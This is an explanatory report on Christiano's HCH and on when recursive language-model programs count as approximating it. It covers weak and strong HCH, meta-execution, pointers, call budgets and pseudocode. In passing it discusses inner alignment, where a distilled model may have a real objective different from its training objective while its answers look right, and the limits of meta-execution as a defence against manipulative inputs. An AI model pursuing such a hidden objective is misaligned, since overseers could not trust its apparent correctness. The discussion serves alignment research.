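# When a self-calling language-model program counts as an approximation of HCH

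## HCH and what it means for a program to approximate it

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised way of answering questions. A human receives a question and may consult a machine, which answers each query exactly as she would if she could consult the same machine. In effect, she consults a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, forming a tree of any size. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), offered this in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted 29 January 2016) as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment".

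Nobody can build HCH, because it requires an unlimited supply of copies of one person. But programs with a similar structure are now common. In these programs, a language model (a system that produces text in reply to text) receives a large task, splits it, and sends the parts to new instances of itself. People often compare such programs to HCH. The comparison matters because some alignment researchers hope that HCH would be safe as well as capable, and a program that approximates HCH might share some of that safety. Whether a program does approximate HCH depends on which of their properties are compared.

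### A definition that refers to itself

Write H for the base agent, the human who does the thinking everywhere in the tree, and H(q, M) for the reply that H gives to question q when H may consult machine M. Christiano's definition then takes one line:

    HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

HCH stands on both sides because the machine that H consults is HCH itself. To compute anything with the equation, one starts from a bottom level where H works alone and builds upwards:

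    HCH₀(q) = H(q, no machine)
    HCHₙ(q) = H(q, HCHₙ₋₁)

Here n counts the levels below the top. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* is a survey by Ought, a research organisation that studies how people can split hard questions among themselves. It limits the total number of calls to H rather than the number of levels, and HCH is the case with no limit.

Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?". The human at the top never does the long multiplication. She asks three questions and copies out the last reply:

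    What is 351 × 5019?
    ├── What is 300 × 5019?                      → 1,505,700
    ├── What is 50 × 5019?                       → 250,950
    └── What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019?     → 1,761,669
    Reply: 1,761,669

She splits the problem into 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019. She needs no help with the last, so she writes 5,019 straight into the sum. Each question in the tree has its own node, which is an instance of H with its own input and reply. A request from one node to another is a subcall. The node that multiplies 300 by 5,019 sees only that question and nothing about 351. It could split its question again (3 × 5,019, then add two zeros), but here all three subcalls are leaf calls, which end a branch because the node replies without asking anyone else.

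Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of human and of thinking time per human. Ought gives each person 15 minutes. Another commenter asked what a tree with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day of thought per person could do. Such a tree has 1,111,111,111 nodes, which amounts to about three million years of human work. Christiano guessed that it could do something like get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, provided that nodes may also pass pointers (references to data that a node can hand on unread). He added that most people are less optimistic.

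The equation defining HCH can also have more than one solution. Suppose H responds to some question by putting the same question to the machine and repeating the answer. The equation then reduces to HCH(q) = HCH(q), which every possible answer satisfies. A commenter on the post suggested a worse possible solution, a "universal answer" so persuasive that any human who reads it repeats it. Christiano agreed that when chains of questions may never end, the choice of H does not determine HCH, and that ruling out a bad solution would take separate work. The bounded version avoids this ambiguity because each level depends on one that is already defined. But if everyone passes the question down unchanged, the top node still receives only what H would have said unaided. The tree improves on that only when H answers the questions she can manage and breaks the others into easier ones.

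### The program that calls itself

Put a language model where the definition has a human, and the bounded equation becomes a program of ten lines:

    answer(question, depth):
        notes ← [question]
        may_ask ← (depth > 0)
        repeat:
            step ← model(notes, may_ask)
            if step is a reply:
                return step.text
            subquestion ← step.text
            subanswer ← answer(subquestion, depth − 1)
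            append subquestion and subanswer to notes

The recursive call is in the second-last line. The inner call starts with fresh notes that contain only the subquestion, and it returns only the subanswer to the outer call. If H replaces the model and depth is unbounded, these lines compute HCH whenever they finish.

Published programs vary this pattern. In an early one, from *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (2023), the model answers a question and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. It stops if the rating is high or if it has reached the limit on depth or turns. Otherwise it writes subquestions and receives their answers as hints. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives the model special markers for opening a call and returning from it, and defines the result as a partial function, which has no value for some inputs. If any call fails to return, the whole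 computation has no answer. This differs from Christiano's equation in the case of the human who only relays her question, where every answer satisfies the equation but the program produces none.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same arrangement as a stack of frames. The running model reads only the top frame, and a child returns only its answer to its parent. The system in Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's *Recursive Language Models* (2025) differs more from the ten lines. It stores the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code that inspects the prompt and calls models on pieces of it, in loops if needed.

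### Amplification, distillation and the limit

The other route towards HCH is training. Amplification makes a more capable system by letting an agent consult many copies of itself or of an assistant. Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce what the slow, amplified system does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) combines the two. A human H takes a question, asks a model X a series of subquestions, and composes an answer from X's replies. A second model learns to imitate how H asks subquestions and composes answers, so that H does not have to supply every training example. X then learns to predict the answers that the second model produces with X's help. At first X's replies are noise, so X can learn to answer only the questions that H can answer unaided. X's answers to these questions then help H answer slightly harder ones,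 which X learns in turn, and the process repeats.

Each successful round adds a level to the bounded equation, because the new X imitates H with access to the old X. Hubinger (2020) described the limit of this process in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. If M is the model and Amp(M) is a human answering with access to M, then training M to imitate Amp(M) tends towards a model that amplification no longer changes. At that point M = Amp(M), which is Christiano's one-line equation. HCH is thus the ideal limit that imitation-based amplification aims for. Hubinger notes in a footnote that reaching it would require infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Christiano had already named some variants that could be built, such as HCHᴾ, in which a prediction algorithm P replaces the human.

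### Same structure, same answers, same safety

A structural approximation of HCH is a program that has the parts and the permitted information flows of an HCH tree. A behavioural approximation is a program that gives the answers a specified HCH tree would give. The tree must be specified because a different human, or another hour of thought per node, makes a different tree. One can check structure by reading the code, but checking behaviour requires the tree's answers, which nobody has for most interesting questions.

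A program can have HCH's recursive structure without giving the answers HCH would give. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on multiple-choice questions about large code repositories. With the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, it scored 66 without subcalls and 56 with one level of subcalls, the part of the system that resembles HCH. Subcalls can also help. With GPT-5 as the top-level model, the score on a task about pairs of entries in a long list rose from 43.9 without subcalls to 76.0 with three levels. On the code questions, GPT-5 scored 58 without subcalls, 62 with one level, 66 with two and 58 with three. These scores are only indirect evidence, because they compare the program's answers with an answer key and not with HCH's answers. Still, a sensible person who could answer a question alone should not do worse when given assistants she is free to ignore, so a model that does worse with subcalls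 is probably not using its copies as the H in the definition would.

The distilled model X of Christiano and colleagues is the opposite case, because it gives the answers without the structure. They tested their method on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a directed graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, H, and split up the questions. X learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. But the finished X makes no subcalls, since the decomposition was used only to generate training data. Christiano and colleagues expect the learned procedure to differ in general from the one H used. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* goes further, saying that no agent thinks like an HCH at any stage of the process and that the closest resemblance comes during amplification,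 while copies are dividing up the work.

These experiments could show agreement because the tasks had computable answers. They don't show whether a model would reproduce a tree of humans who split up messy questions about the world. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Even if a program matches HCH in structure, in answers, or in both, the argument for HCH's safety may not carry over to it. Hubinger's version of the argument relies on HCH consisting entirely of humans. Designers can influence what those humans do, so they can hope to ensure that all the optimisation in the system comes from people. A program with a language model at every node can keep the whole structure, but it no longer consists of humans. A distilled model faces a different problem, which Hubinger calls inner alignment. Training may produce a model whose real objective differs from the training objective,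 even if its answers look right on every question anyone has tried.

The argument is also disputed for HCH itself. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections, compares a large aggregate of agents to Searle's Chinese Room, where a person who knows no Chinese follows rules that produce fluent Chinese replies. That person cannot use the room to order the food he likes. By the same reasoning, if the aggregate understands things that none of its members do, their good intentions need not govern how it uses that understanding. Christiano himself expected good results, at best, only from a human who is prudent and wise. He saw a tension in this requirement, because a more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable.

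### Three readings of HCH

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether a given program approximates HCH. Adam Shimi's distinction between three readings of HCH explains much of this disagreement.

HCH can be read as a definition of enlightened judgment. The definition should then fit what we already believe about good judgment, for instance that good judgment weighs several perspectives and does not shift without new information. Objections point to places where it doesn't fit. One objection, adapted from Joe Collman's argument about debate between AI systems, is that a sufficiently altruistic H might ignore the question and use the reply to convey something more important, such as a cure for a disease. That might be admirable, but it is hardly an enlightened judgment about the question.

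HCH can also be treated as an alignment scheme, or as a partial one. It specifies more about how to build a system than a bare definition of what people truly want, and the natural questions are how closely a real system can approximate it and what resources that takes. Ought's experiments with teams of people fit this view, since they assume that HCH is aligned and test how much bounded trees can do.

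Finally, HCH can be treated as a model of computation, like a Turing machine. One replaces the human with a well-defined primitive, such as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, and asks what a tree of these primitives can compute. Abram Demski's comparison of HCH with logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, takes this approach.

If HCH is read as a model of computation, the ten-line program with a language model inside is a bounded HCH with an unusual H. It doesn't qualify under the reading of HCH as a definition of a person's judgment, unless there is reason to treat the model's replies as that person's. The distilled X has no tree, so it isn't an instance of the computation, but it is what the whole process was meant to produce if HCH is a target for an alignment scheme. Much of the argument over what "counts" is about which of these readings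 to use, so more detail about the programs will not settle it.

### Five features and three grades

A structural comparison can at least be exact. Ought's taxonomy is close to a checklist. It relates existing and proposed systems to mechanisms such as recursion, pointers, persistence and reflection, though Ought warns that the resulting table is "an extremely lossy projection". This report takes the five features below from that taxonomy and from Christiano's posts, but neither source presents them as a test of approximation.

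| Feature | What to ask of the program |
|---|---|
| Recursion | Can a subcall make subcalls of its own? |
| Context isolation | Does a node see only the message sent to it and what it deliberately looks up from there? |
| Message passing | Can messages carry pointers as well as plain text, and how much may a node read at once? |
| State | What persists once a node has replied? |
| Who answers | Is the base agent a human, a model that imitates one, or something else, and is it the same at every node? |

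A feature is graded *met* when the program's design guarantees it on every run, *partly met* when the design allows it without enforcing it or supplies a restricted form, and *not met* when the program lacks it or works against it. The grade can depend on the version of HCH, because weak HCH discards a node after it replies and strong HCH lets other nodes consult it again. The five grades do not add up to a score, because deeper recursion does not strengthen a safety argument that requires isolated nodes.

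## Weak HCH, strong HCH and meta-execution

The one-line definition of HCH doesn't specify what H may send to the machine or what happens to a copy of H once she has replied. Weak HCH allows only plain text and discards each copy after it replies, whereas strong HCH also allows pointers and keeps the copy available. Meta-execution adds a layer around strong HCH, so that the copies work out what another agent should do next instead of doing the task themselves.

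Writers use the name "HCH" for both the weak and strong versions. After describing strong HCH, Christiano used "HCH" to mean that version, while many readers kept using it for the weak one. The variants also differ in theoretical power. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* lists training towards weak HCH under EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and training towards strong HCH under R, the problems that some algorithm can always solve.

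A change that brings a program closer to one variant of HCH can take it further from another. For example, a program that keeps its helpers available for follow-up questions moves closer to strong HCH and further from weak HCH. The claim that it "approximates HCH" is therefore incomplete without the name of the variant.

### Weak HCH

A node in weak HCH starts with only a single text question. It can send a subquestion to a new node or reply, also in text, and it ends after replying. The parent keeps the reply but cannot contact the node that wrote it. The ten-line `answer` program has exactly this form.

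So a parent must include everything the child needs in the question. The child must include anything the parent might later want in its reply, such as its reasons and the passages it relied on, because anything it leaves out is lost.

Weak and strong HCH can both branch, so branching doesn't distinguish them. The definition doesn't limit H to one query, and the node that multiplied 351 by 5,019 made three. Some readers have taken weak HCH to be a single chain of people, in which each node makes at most one subcall, because the usual description mentions only one copy at each level. A chain is enough to compute a factorial, since a node computing 5! can ask for 4! and multiply the reply by 5. A chain is poorly suited to "Should I get laser eye surgery?", where a sensible person would ask separately about the risks, the cost and the alternatives. At least one published explanation of the variants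 described weak HCH as a chain until a reader's puzzlement over the surgery question led its author to correct it.

### Strong HCH

Strong HCH lets messages contain pointers to other messages or to agents, as well as text. In Ought's version, H can put parts of her question, such as the two numbers in a multiplication, in square brackets. The next node receives the question with markers in place of those parts. It can open a marker to read the contents, or pass the marker to another node without reading them.

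The other change lets a node continue a conversation. Ought separates creating an agent from sending it a message. Creating one gives H a pointer, @1, to an agent that has observed nothing yet. When H sends a message to @1, she gets back a reply and a new pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after that exchange. A follow-up to @2 produces another reply and @3. All three pointers keep working, because each exchange makes a new version of the agent and leaves the old one unchanged. If a badly worded follow-up sends the conversation in a useless direction, H can return to @2, where the agent has no memory of that attempt, and try other words.

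The whole structure fits in a short program, leaving aside any limit on the number of calls:

    send(agent, message):
        notes ← agent's notes + message
        repeat:
            step ← model(notes)
            if step is "look at p":
                append the text of p to notes
            if step is "spawn":
                append a pointer to an agent with no notes
            if step is "send m to a":
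                reply, a′ ← send(a, m)
                append reply and a pointer to a′ to notes
            if step is "reply r":
                return r and a pointer to an agent with notes + r

When a node looks at p, it sees the text of p, but any pointers inside that text stay closed until the node opens them too. The last line gives strong HCH its memory. Like `answer`, the program returns the reply, but it also returns a pointer to everything the node saw and did to produce that reply.

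Weak HCH is this program with four restrictions: there is no "look" step, messages cannot contain pointers, "spawn" and "send" are merged into one step so that every message goes to a new agent, and the second return value of `send` is discarded. A strong tree can therefore imitate a weak one by not using its extra freedom. Ought notes that strong HCH is less tidy. A weak node has one question, some working and one reply, whereas a strong node's notes become a running record of observations and actions, with no single question at the top.

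When the base agent is a language model, the program can easily go back to @2 by loading saved notes. Nobody can rewind a person this way, so Ought instead shows the notes to another worker and accepts losing whatever the first worker was thinking but didn't write down.

Some looser descriptions of strong HCH give the agents a shared memory that all of them can read and write. In the program above, by contrast, no node can alter what another node holds, so information travels only in messages and through pointers that one node passes to another. A group of software agents that all edit the same files may therefore fit the looser description but not the definition used here.

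### Meta-execution

Christiano proposed meta-execution as a way to build a more capable and robust agent from copies of an agent A while keeping A's values. It combines strong HCH, a level of indirection, and a data format for nested messages that he calls annotated functional programming.

An agent, in this setting, is something that has a state (roughly, its memory), receives an input, and produces an action and a new state. Meta-execution computes that step by asking a question about it. The surrounding program, which is ordinary fixed code, writes one message:

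    What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?

Here [red] and [blue] are pointers. The state might hold years of records and the input might be a book, but the message that contains them is a single line. The program creates a fresh copy of A and hands it this message. From then on, that copy and every further copy can do four things:

- **Look** at a part of the tree of messages that it can't currently see, by following a pointer.
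- **Spawn** a new agent, and receive a pointer to it.
- **Send** a message to an agent and see the reply. The sender can build new messages inside the message by writing them in parentheses, as in "Which is earlier, (the date in [green]) or [purple]?"
- **Reply**, which ends its own computation and returns a message to the agent that asked.

These are the same four steps as in the program for strong HCH, so someone who watched only the nodes at work could not tell a strong HCH tree from a meta-execution tree. The two programs differ in the question they give the top node and in what they do with the final reply.

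That reply describes what the whole system should do, but the program can't carry it out directly, because it is a message in free text and may be mostly pointers. So the program asks an agent smaller and smaller questions about it. It begins with "What string should the agent output?" and receives another message. It asks for the first character of that string, then for the rest of the string, and repeats this until nothing is left. For each character it asks for the ASCII code, the standard number computers use for it. For each number it asks whether the number is zero and, if not, whether it is even.

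Suppose the string begins with "N", whose code is 78. The program finds that 78 is not zero and is even. It can then halve the number, round down and ask again, which gives 39, 19, 9, 4, 2, 1 and finally 0. The answers before the final zero are even, odd, odd, odd, even, even, odd. With even as 0 and odd as 1, these are the binary digits of 78 from right to left. The fixed code only has to recognize "yes" and "no", and it repeats the question if it gets any other reply.

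After determining the string, the program requests the state the agent should end up in. A state is itself a message, so the program doesn't need to parse this reply. It keeps the state and makes [red] refer to it in the next round.

### What the level of indirection adds

Donovan, a reader who found the indirection hard to understand, asked publicly what meta-execution would look like without it. Donovan guessed that the tree would start with the specific question one wants answered, instead of the generic question of what an agent should do next. The definitions support this guess, because meta-execution without the generic opening question and the parsing of the final reply is strong HCH with nested messages. Its nodes can still use pointers to handle a book that none of them could read whole, but the top node receives the specific question directly.

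Ought's account starts with any mechanism that works by calling H, and replaces H with a substitute, X. X makes no judgments itself. When it receives a piece of work, it wraps the situation in pointers, turns it into a question about what the worker in that situation should do, and passes the question to a second copy of the mechanism, which does call H. All the thinking still comes from H, but instead of doing the task, she takes small steps in deciding how somebody else should do it.

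If the original tree has 10 decisions by H, and the tree behind each decision needs 20 calls to H, the total is 200 calls.

The wrapping can go down to single letters. In Ought's illustration, the pointer #1 leads to a message that describes a question by its first word, #2, and its remaining words, #3. The message at #2 describes that word by its first letter, which is "R", and its remaining letters. A person who has opened only #1 knows that somebody has asked a question but not what it is about.

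One benefit of working this way is that the system can store H's choices and reuse them instead of asking her again. If she chooses an action before opening a pointer, the same choice applies to every situation that looks the same while the pointer is unopened. For example, her first move on a question about a contract can also serve for a question about a recipe.

Examining an input piece by piece may also protect H from inputs that might cause bad behavior, such as a manipulative argument or a passage written to trip up a reader. Each copy could read one word or one premise and answer questions about it for the others, so perhaps no single node would see the input in its harmful form. This protection is limited because some copy must eventually judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and dividing up the input doesn't correct a fault in H's judgment at that point.

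Donovan also asked whether HCH and nested messages mainly supply capability while the indirection mainly supplies security (here, making it harder to find inputs that cause bad behaviour). These roles seem to overlap. Security also depends on the nested messages, because piecemeal reading requires them. The indirection also adds capability by giving the system a state that carries over from one round to the next, which a tree for answering single questions lacks. Christiano expected one mechanism to provide both capability and security. He later concluded that meta-execution can't achieve the security goal on its own, though he still thought the general approach plausible. Adding a planning layer above a program's workers therefore isn't enough to show that the program is secure.

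### A follow-up about one clause

The three structures differ most clearly in practice when a parent gets an unclear answer. Suppose a buyer with a sixty-page contract wants to know whether she can cancel an order because the supplier hasn't repaired a fault. She posted notice of the fault on 1 June, the supplier received it on 5 June, and today is 3 July. The top node asks a child how long the supplier has for repairs, and the child replies "Thirty days from notice". The supplier's time ran out on 1 July if the thirty days run from posting, but lasts until 5 July if they run from receipt. The child read the definitions clause, which says that notice counts from receipt, but left this out of its reply.

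**In weak HCH**, the parent holds the text of the contract because it can't receive a pointer to it. To ask its first question, the parent copied the repairs and definitions clauses into the message. The child that answered saw only that message and no longer exists.

The follow-up must go to a new node. If the parent writes only "From posting or from receipt?", the new node lacks the context to interpret it. The parent has to copy both clauses again and state the question in full. To have the new node reconcile its answer with the earlier one, the parent must also include the earlier question and reply. The new node then reads the definitions and repeats the reasoning that the first child had already done. The parent could have avoided this by asking the first child to report its working, but it would have had to foresee the problem.

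**In strong HCH**, the parent doesn't need to have read the contract. It passes pointers, and the exchange looks like this:

    spawn
        → @1
    send to @1: "How long does [repairs clause] of [contract] allow?"
        → "Thirty days from notice", @2
    send to @2: "From posting or from receipt?"
        → "From receipt", @3

The first message is enough for the child to find the repairs clause and, from there, the definitions. When it replies, its notes contain the question, both clauses and its own answer, and @2 leads to all of this. The parent, which still hasn't seen either clause, can therefore ask its follow-up in five words without repeating anything.

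It can also give @2 to another agent, such as one studying the cancellation clause, so that agent can question the reader of the repairs clause directly. Weak HCH doesn't allow this, because the parent has to relay every message between its children.

The drawback of memory is that if the child misread the definitions the first time, the misreading is still in its notes when the follow-up arrives. In weak HCH, a fresh node would at least read the clause anew. A parent in strong HCH can get the same check by spawning a new agent, but only if it decides to.

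In Ought's version of **meta-execution**, where X replaces H throughout the tree, the puzzled parent is a state rather than a single node. That state, [red], contains the buyer's question, the contract and a pointer to the helper that dealt with repairs. The input, [blue], contains the reply "Thirty days from notice". A fresh node is asked the generic question of what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue], and at first it sees the contents of neither.

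The first node looks at [blue] and reads the reply, then looks at [red] and finds a pointer, [green], to the buyer's question. It spawns an agent and asks whether (the reply [blue]) is precise enough to settle [green]. That agent opens what it needs, notices the dates, and answers that it must know when notice counts as given. The first node can now reply that the parent should ask the helper whether the period runs from posting or from receipt, and that the parent's new state should record that this point is open. The program parses this reply and carries it out.

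The helper works in the same way. Its memory of the repairs clause is a state behind a pointer, and the follow-up is its new input. A fresh node receives another generic question, follows the pointers into the old state, and finds the definition of notice there. No node has to copy the clause out again, but some node has to read it again, because the node that first read it isn't the one now deciding what the helper should say. The five-word follow-up has started two trees. In exchange, the nodes that decide what to ask don't have to read the contract at all, and many nodes can share the reading of any one clause.

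### The three structures compared

In the table, a program has a given structure only if it has every feature marked "required" and none marked "forbidden". Features marked "permitted" make no difference. The entries describe what a structure makes available to its nodes, whether or not they use it on a given run.

| Feature | Weak HCH | Strong HCH | Meta-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A node can make several subcalls, which can make their own | Required | Required | Required |
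| The same base agent at every node | Required | Required | Required |
| A fresh node for every subcall | Required | Permitted | Permitted |
| Pointers to data in messages | Forbidden | Required | Required |
| Pointers to agents in messages | Forbidden | Required | Required |
| Follow-up messages to an agent that remembers the earlier exchange | Forbidden | Required | Required |
| Access to older versions of an agent | Forbidden | Required | Required |
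| Overwriting an existing message or agent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The whole task reaches the top node as plain text | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The opening question is what an agent should do next | Permitted | Permitted | Required |
| The program turns the final reply into an action and a new state | Permitted | Permitted | Required |

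## Recursion: calls, depth and budgets

Because HCH is defined in terms of itself, a copy of H anywhere in the tree can consult the machine exactly as the H at the top can. The criterion for recursion is therefore that a child must have every right its parent has, including the right to make subcalls to children with the same rights. A right is a kind of action that the program offers a node, such as asking a question, searching the web or running code. The definition requires a child to answer as its parent would have in its place, which it won't always do if the parent can search the web and the child can't.

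Nodes can have the same rights but different allowances, and a node doesn't have to use its rights. The three children in the multiplication example could have made subcalls but didn't.

### Pipelines, loops and single layers

Suppose a town asks whether it should build a flood wall. A fixed pipeline follows steps that its designer chose beforehand: one call summarises the engineers' report, another lists the costs, and the last writes the recommendation. None of these calls can add another, however many the pipeline contains. If the answer depends on who owns the riverbank, and the designer didn't think of that, no call will check who owns it.

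A loop that revises a draft is what Ought calls iteration. Each worker receives the task x, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. With three calls it looks like this, where "init" is the blank draft and the innermost call happens first:

    f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The brackets are nested, but no worker here decides to call another. The loop calls each worker in turn and hands over the whole task every time. In Ought's formula for recursion, H receives the ability to make calls instead of a draft:

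    f(x, n) = H(x, H with a limit of n calls)

Now H decides what to ask and whether to ask at all.

Ought tried both recursion and iteration with people. Its web app Mosaic gave them trees of questions, and a simpler app, Relay, had them work in sequence for ten minutes each, passing notes to the next person. Ought (2018) reported 281 Relay attempts at 40 mathematical programming puzzles, and participants solved four of the puzzles. This is weak evidence about iteration itself, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone with any amount of time. In theory, iteration and recursion can each carry out any computation if they have pointers. They differ in who divides the work and how much of it each worker has to handle.

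A single layer of parallel calls comes closest to recursion without being recursive. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a person with 15 minutes who can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, and then a version in which each of those assistants has 100 assistants too. The second version raises the number of workers from 101 to 10,101 and also lets an assistant split a hard question herself. An assistant who has to say how likely a flood is may find that it depends on rainfall, the height of the river and a dam upstream. In a single layer, she must handle all three in her 15 minutes, so the person at the top has to guess in advance how finely to split the task.

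### How the recursion ends

In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends. If the human (Hugh, in the post) responds to a question by asking the machine, then the simulated Hugh must do the same, and so must the next. If Hugh doesn't ask, the machine isn't used. Kennaway also asked what would make a Hugh far down the tree who does answer different from the Hughs above him who didn't.

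Another commenter, Vaniver, replied in effect that the Hughs differ in the questions they receive. If each Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the tower is infinite and no one does any work. But a Hugh who answers what he can and splits the rest sends down easier questions. In Vaniver's example, the top Hugh can't prove a mathematical conjecture but could if he had lemmas A, B and C. The Hugh who receives A would need three smaller lemmas, and the Hugh who receives the first of those sees a proof and writes it down. The Hughs then pass their proofs back up, and one who gets stuck can report that he made no progress.

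Kennaway then stated the condition more exactly: Hugh may ask only questions that are "smaller" than his own in a well-ordered sense, meaning that no sequence of ever smaller questions goes on forever. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives an example. To work out what state a simple computer is in after i steps, H asks about step i − 1, the nodes below her ask about step i − 2, and so on until step 0, where the answer is the known starting state. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses a similar countdown to prove that a tree's answers are correct. They are correct when the computation has no steps left, and if they are correct with k steps left, they are correct with k + 1.

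Ordinary questions don't have a number attached. Whether the town should build its wall may depend on what houses there will be worth, which depends on whether insurers will cover them, which depends on whether the town builds the wall. Each question looks narrower than the one before, but the third leads back to the first. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass along a count of how many times the question has been divided, or the whole chain of questions above it, so that a node could notice the loop.

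### Questions that never shrink

Without such a safeguard, the equation may have many solutions, as it does for the H who only relays her question, or it may have none. If H always contradicts the machine on a yes-or-no question, no answer satisfies the equation, and each added level switches the answer between yes and no.

Some of the possible solutions are bad. One is the "universal answer" that takes over whoever reads it. The commenter cousin_it imagined another, an HCH that is irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. Each Hugh could hear this from the machine, believe it and pass it on, so the answers would all agree even though no Hugh had seen any evidence.

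Programming has a standard way to choose among the solutions to a recursive definition. According to *Examples of Fixed-point Induction*, a set of lecture slides, the definition means its *least* fixed point, which has a value only where the chain of calls produces one. The slides define a factorial by f(0) = 1 and f(x) = x · f(x − 1) for x above 0. Neither rule covers −1, so f(−1) has no value, even though assigning it one would contradict neither rule. If we read HCH this way, a belief can't enter the tree merely because each copy heard it from the next.

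A program that actually makes the calls behaves like the least fixed point. It either returns something built up from its leaf calls or doesn't return. A Hugh at a leaf can still be wrong, and his error can spread upwards. Training a model to agree with a human who consults that same model doesn't guarantee the least fixed point. The model might settle on any fixed point, which was cousin_it's worry about approximations to HCH.

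### Passing a budget down

A limit on calls ensures that the recursion ends, whatever the questions are. Under Ought's rule, H sets the maximum amount of her own budget that each subcall may use. The subcall returns its reply with a count of what it used, and the program deducts only that amount from her budget.

Take a top node with 100 calls for the whole tree, counting itself, and suppose it asks its subquestions one after another:

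| Call | Most it may use | What it uses | Left for the top node |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top node itself | – | 1 | 99 |
| How likely is a flood? | 40 | 13 | 86 |
| What would the wall cost? | 60 | 60 | 26 |
| What are the alternatives? | 26 | 20 | 6 |

The flood node follows the same rule. It uses one call on itself, which leaves 39, and sends subquestions about rainfall, the river and the dam, each with a limit of 13 calls. Each child uses four calls, one for itself and three for leaf calls, so the flood node uses 13 in total and returns 27 to the top node. Because unused calls return, the top node could offer 126 calls in total without ever having more than 99 available. If the top node had sent its three subquestions at once, its offers could have totaled at most 99.

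Every call uses at least one unit and no node can create more, so the tree can't exceed 100 nodes. This holds even for the H who only relays her question. Her budget allows a chain of 100 copies, and the last one has to answer because it has no units left for another call.

Meta-execution sets its budget in operations, which are smaller units than calls. An agent uses one operation each time it looks at an object or sends a message, out of an initial budget of perhaps a billion, and it must give part of what remains to every message that expects a reply. When it runs out, it must reply at once, but it can send an error message that explains the overrun and asks for more. The node that used all 60 calls on the wall's cost could have sent such a message, and its parent could then have decided whether a better estimate was worth some of the remaining 26 calls.

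Budgets were awkward for people. In most of the Mosaic sessions, each participant had 90 seconds per question, and Ought found that this time pressure might be making the problems harder than necessary. Participants also had no settled norm about whether to use all their time for a subtree or return what they couldn't use well. A program can return unused budget automatically, but the node still has to determine when to stop.

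### The size of the tree

If every node above the bottom makes b subcalls and the tree has d levels below the top, the number of nodes is

    1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

With b = 10, this gives 11 nodes at depth 1, 111 at depth 2 and 1,111 at depth 3. A budget of 100 calls is too small to fill two levels below the top, but it is enough for one narrow branch that goes much deeper.

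The ten-level tree that cousin_it asked Christiano about, with a day of thought per person, has d = 9. A billion of its 1,111,111,111 nodes, or 90 per cent, are at the bottom and have nobody to ask. The tree could finish in ten days if every node sent its ten questions at once, but it would take three million years if every node waited for each reply before writing its next question, because only one person would be working at a time.

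HCH ignores the time each human spends waiting for replies. As Rafael Harth noted in a comment on the post, time has to freeze for her while the tree below her works. Ought considered three substitutes for this with real workers. The first is to pause the clock, but this gives H extra time to think while she waits. The second is to have H specify in advance a simple program that combines the replies, but then she can't think again once she has read them. Ought preferred the third, which is to hand her notes to a different worker after each reply, as it does for follow-up messages in strong HCH.

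Kennaway doubted that the tree gains anything, since it seems to return the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, only faster. That might be right if Hugh had three million years, but in the example he has a day. When Christiano guessed that such a tree could reach general relativity, cousin_it raised a harder objection, that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. In the same reply, cousin_it asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels, and nobody in the thread answered.

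More nodes don't obviously help with this, because they don't make anyone's day longer. If some step in the physics needs a person who is fluent in calculus, the tree has to break that step into pieces that don't require calculus, and it is unclear whether it can. Ought's evidence comes from much easier material, reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes. In Mosaic, they took at least one to two hours. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve these questions reliably, but thought the experiments had probably not reached the problem's central difficulty.

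### Whether a depth limit disqualifies a program

Every program that people can run stops recursing at some depth, so all of them would fail a structural test that required unlimited depth, and the test couldn't distinguish between them. Commenters on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disagreed about whether this limit also undermines the theory behind schemes like HCH. One argued that the ideal versions can't be built, because they would solve problems that, on standard assumptions, no physical machine can solve in a practical amount of time. Safety arguments about the ideal therefore wouldn't establish the safety of what people do build. Another answered that trained models will fall short of the optimum, but that it is still useful to know what would happen there.

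The bounded version of HCH has a built-in depth limit. A single layer of parallel calls, with the same H throughout, gives exactly the answers of HCH₁, whose helpers work alone, so "HCH with depth one" correctly describes its answers. But the program can't reach HCH₂ without redesigning the helpers, because they have no action for making a subcall. The ten-line `answer` program only needs `depth` changed from 1 to 2.

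A depth limit is a budget counted in levels and doesn't disqualify a program, but a rule that children may not make calls does. Raising the starting allowance, with nothing else changed, distinguishes the two. If a child can then make subcalls that it couldn't make before, the limit was a budget. If children still can't make any, the program has two kinds of node, and only one kind can make subcalls as H can.

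The grades for recursion are then:

- **Met:** every node has the same kinds of action, and only a spent allowance can stop a child from making subcalls. The `answer` program meets this with any depth of two or more.
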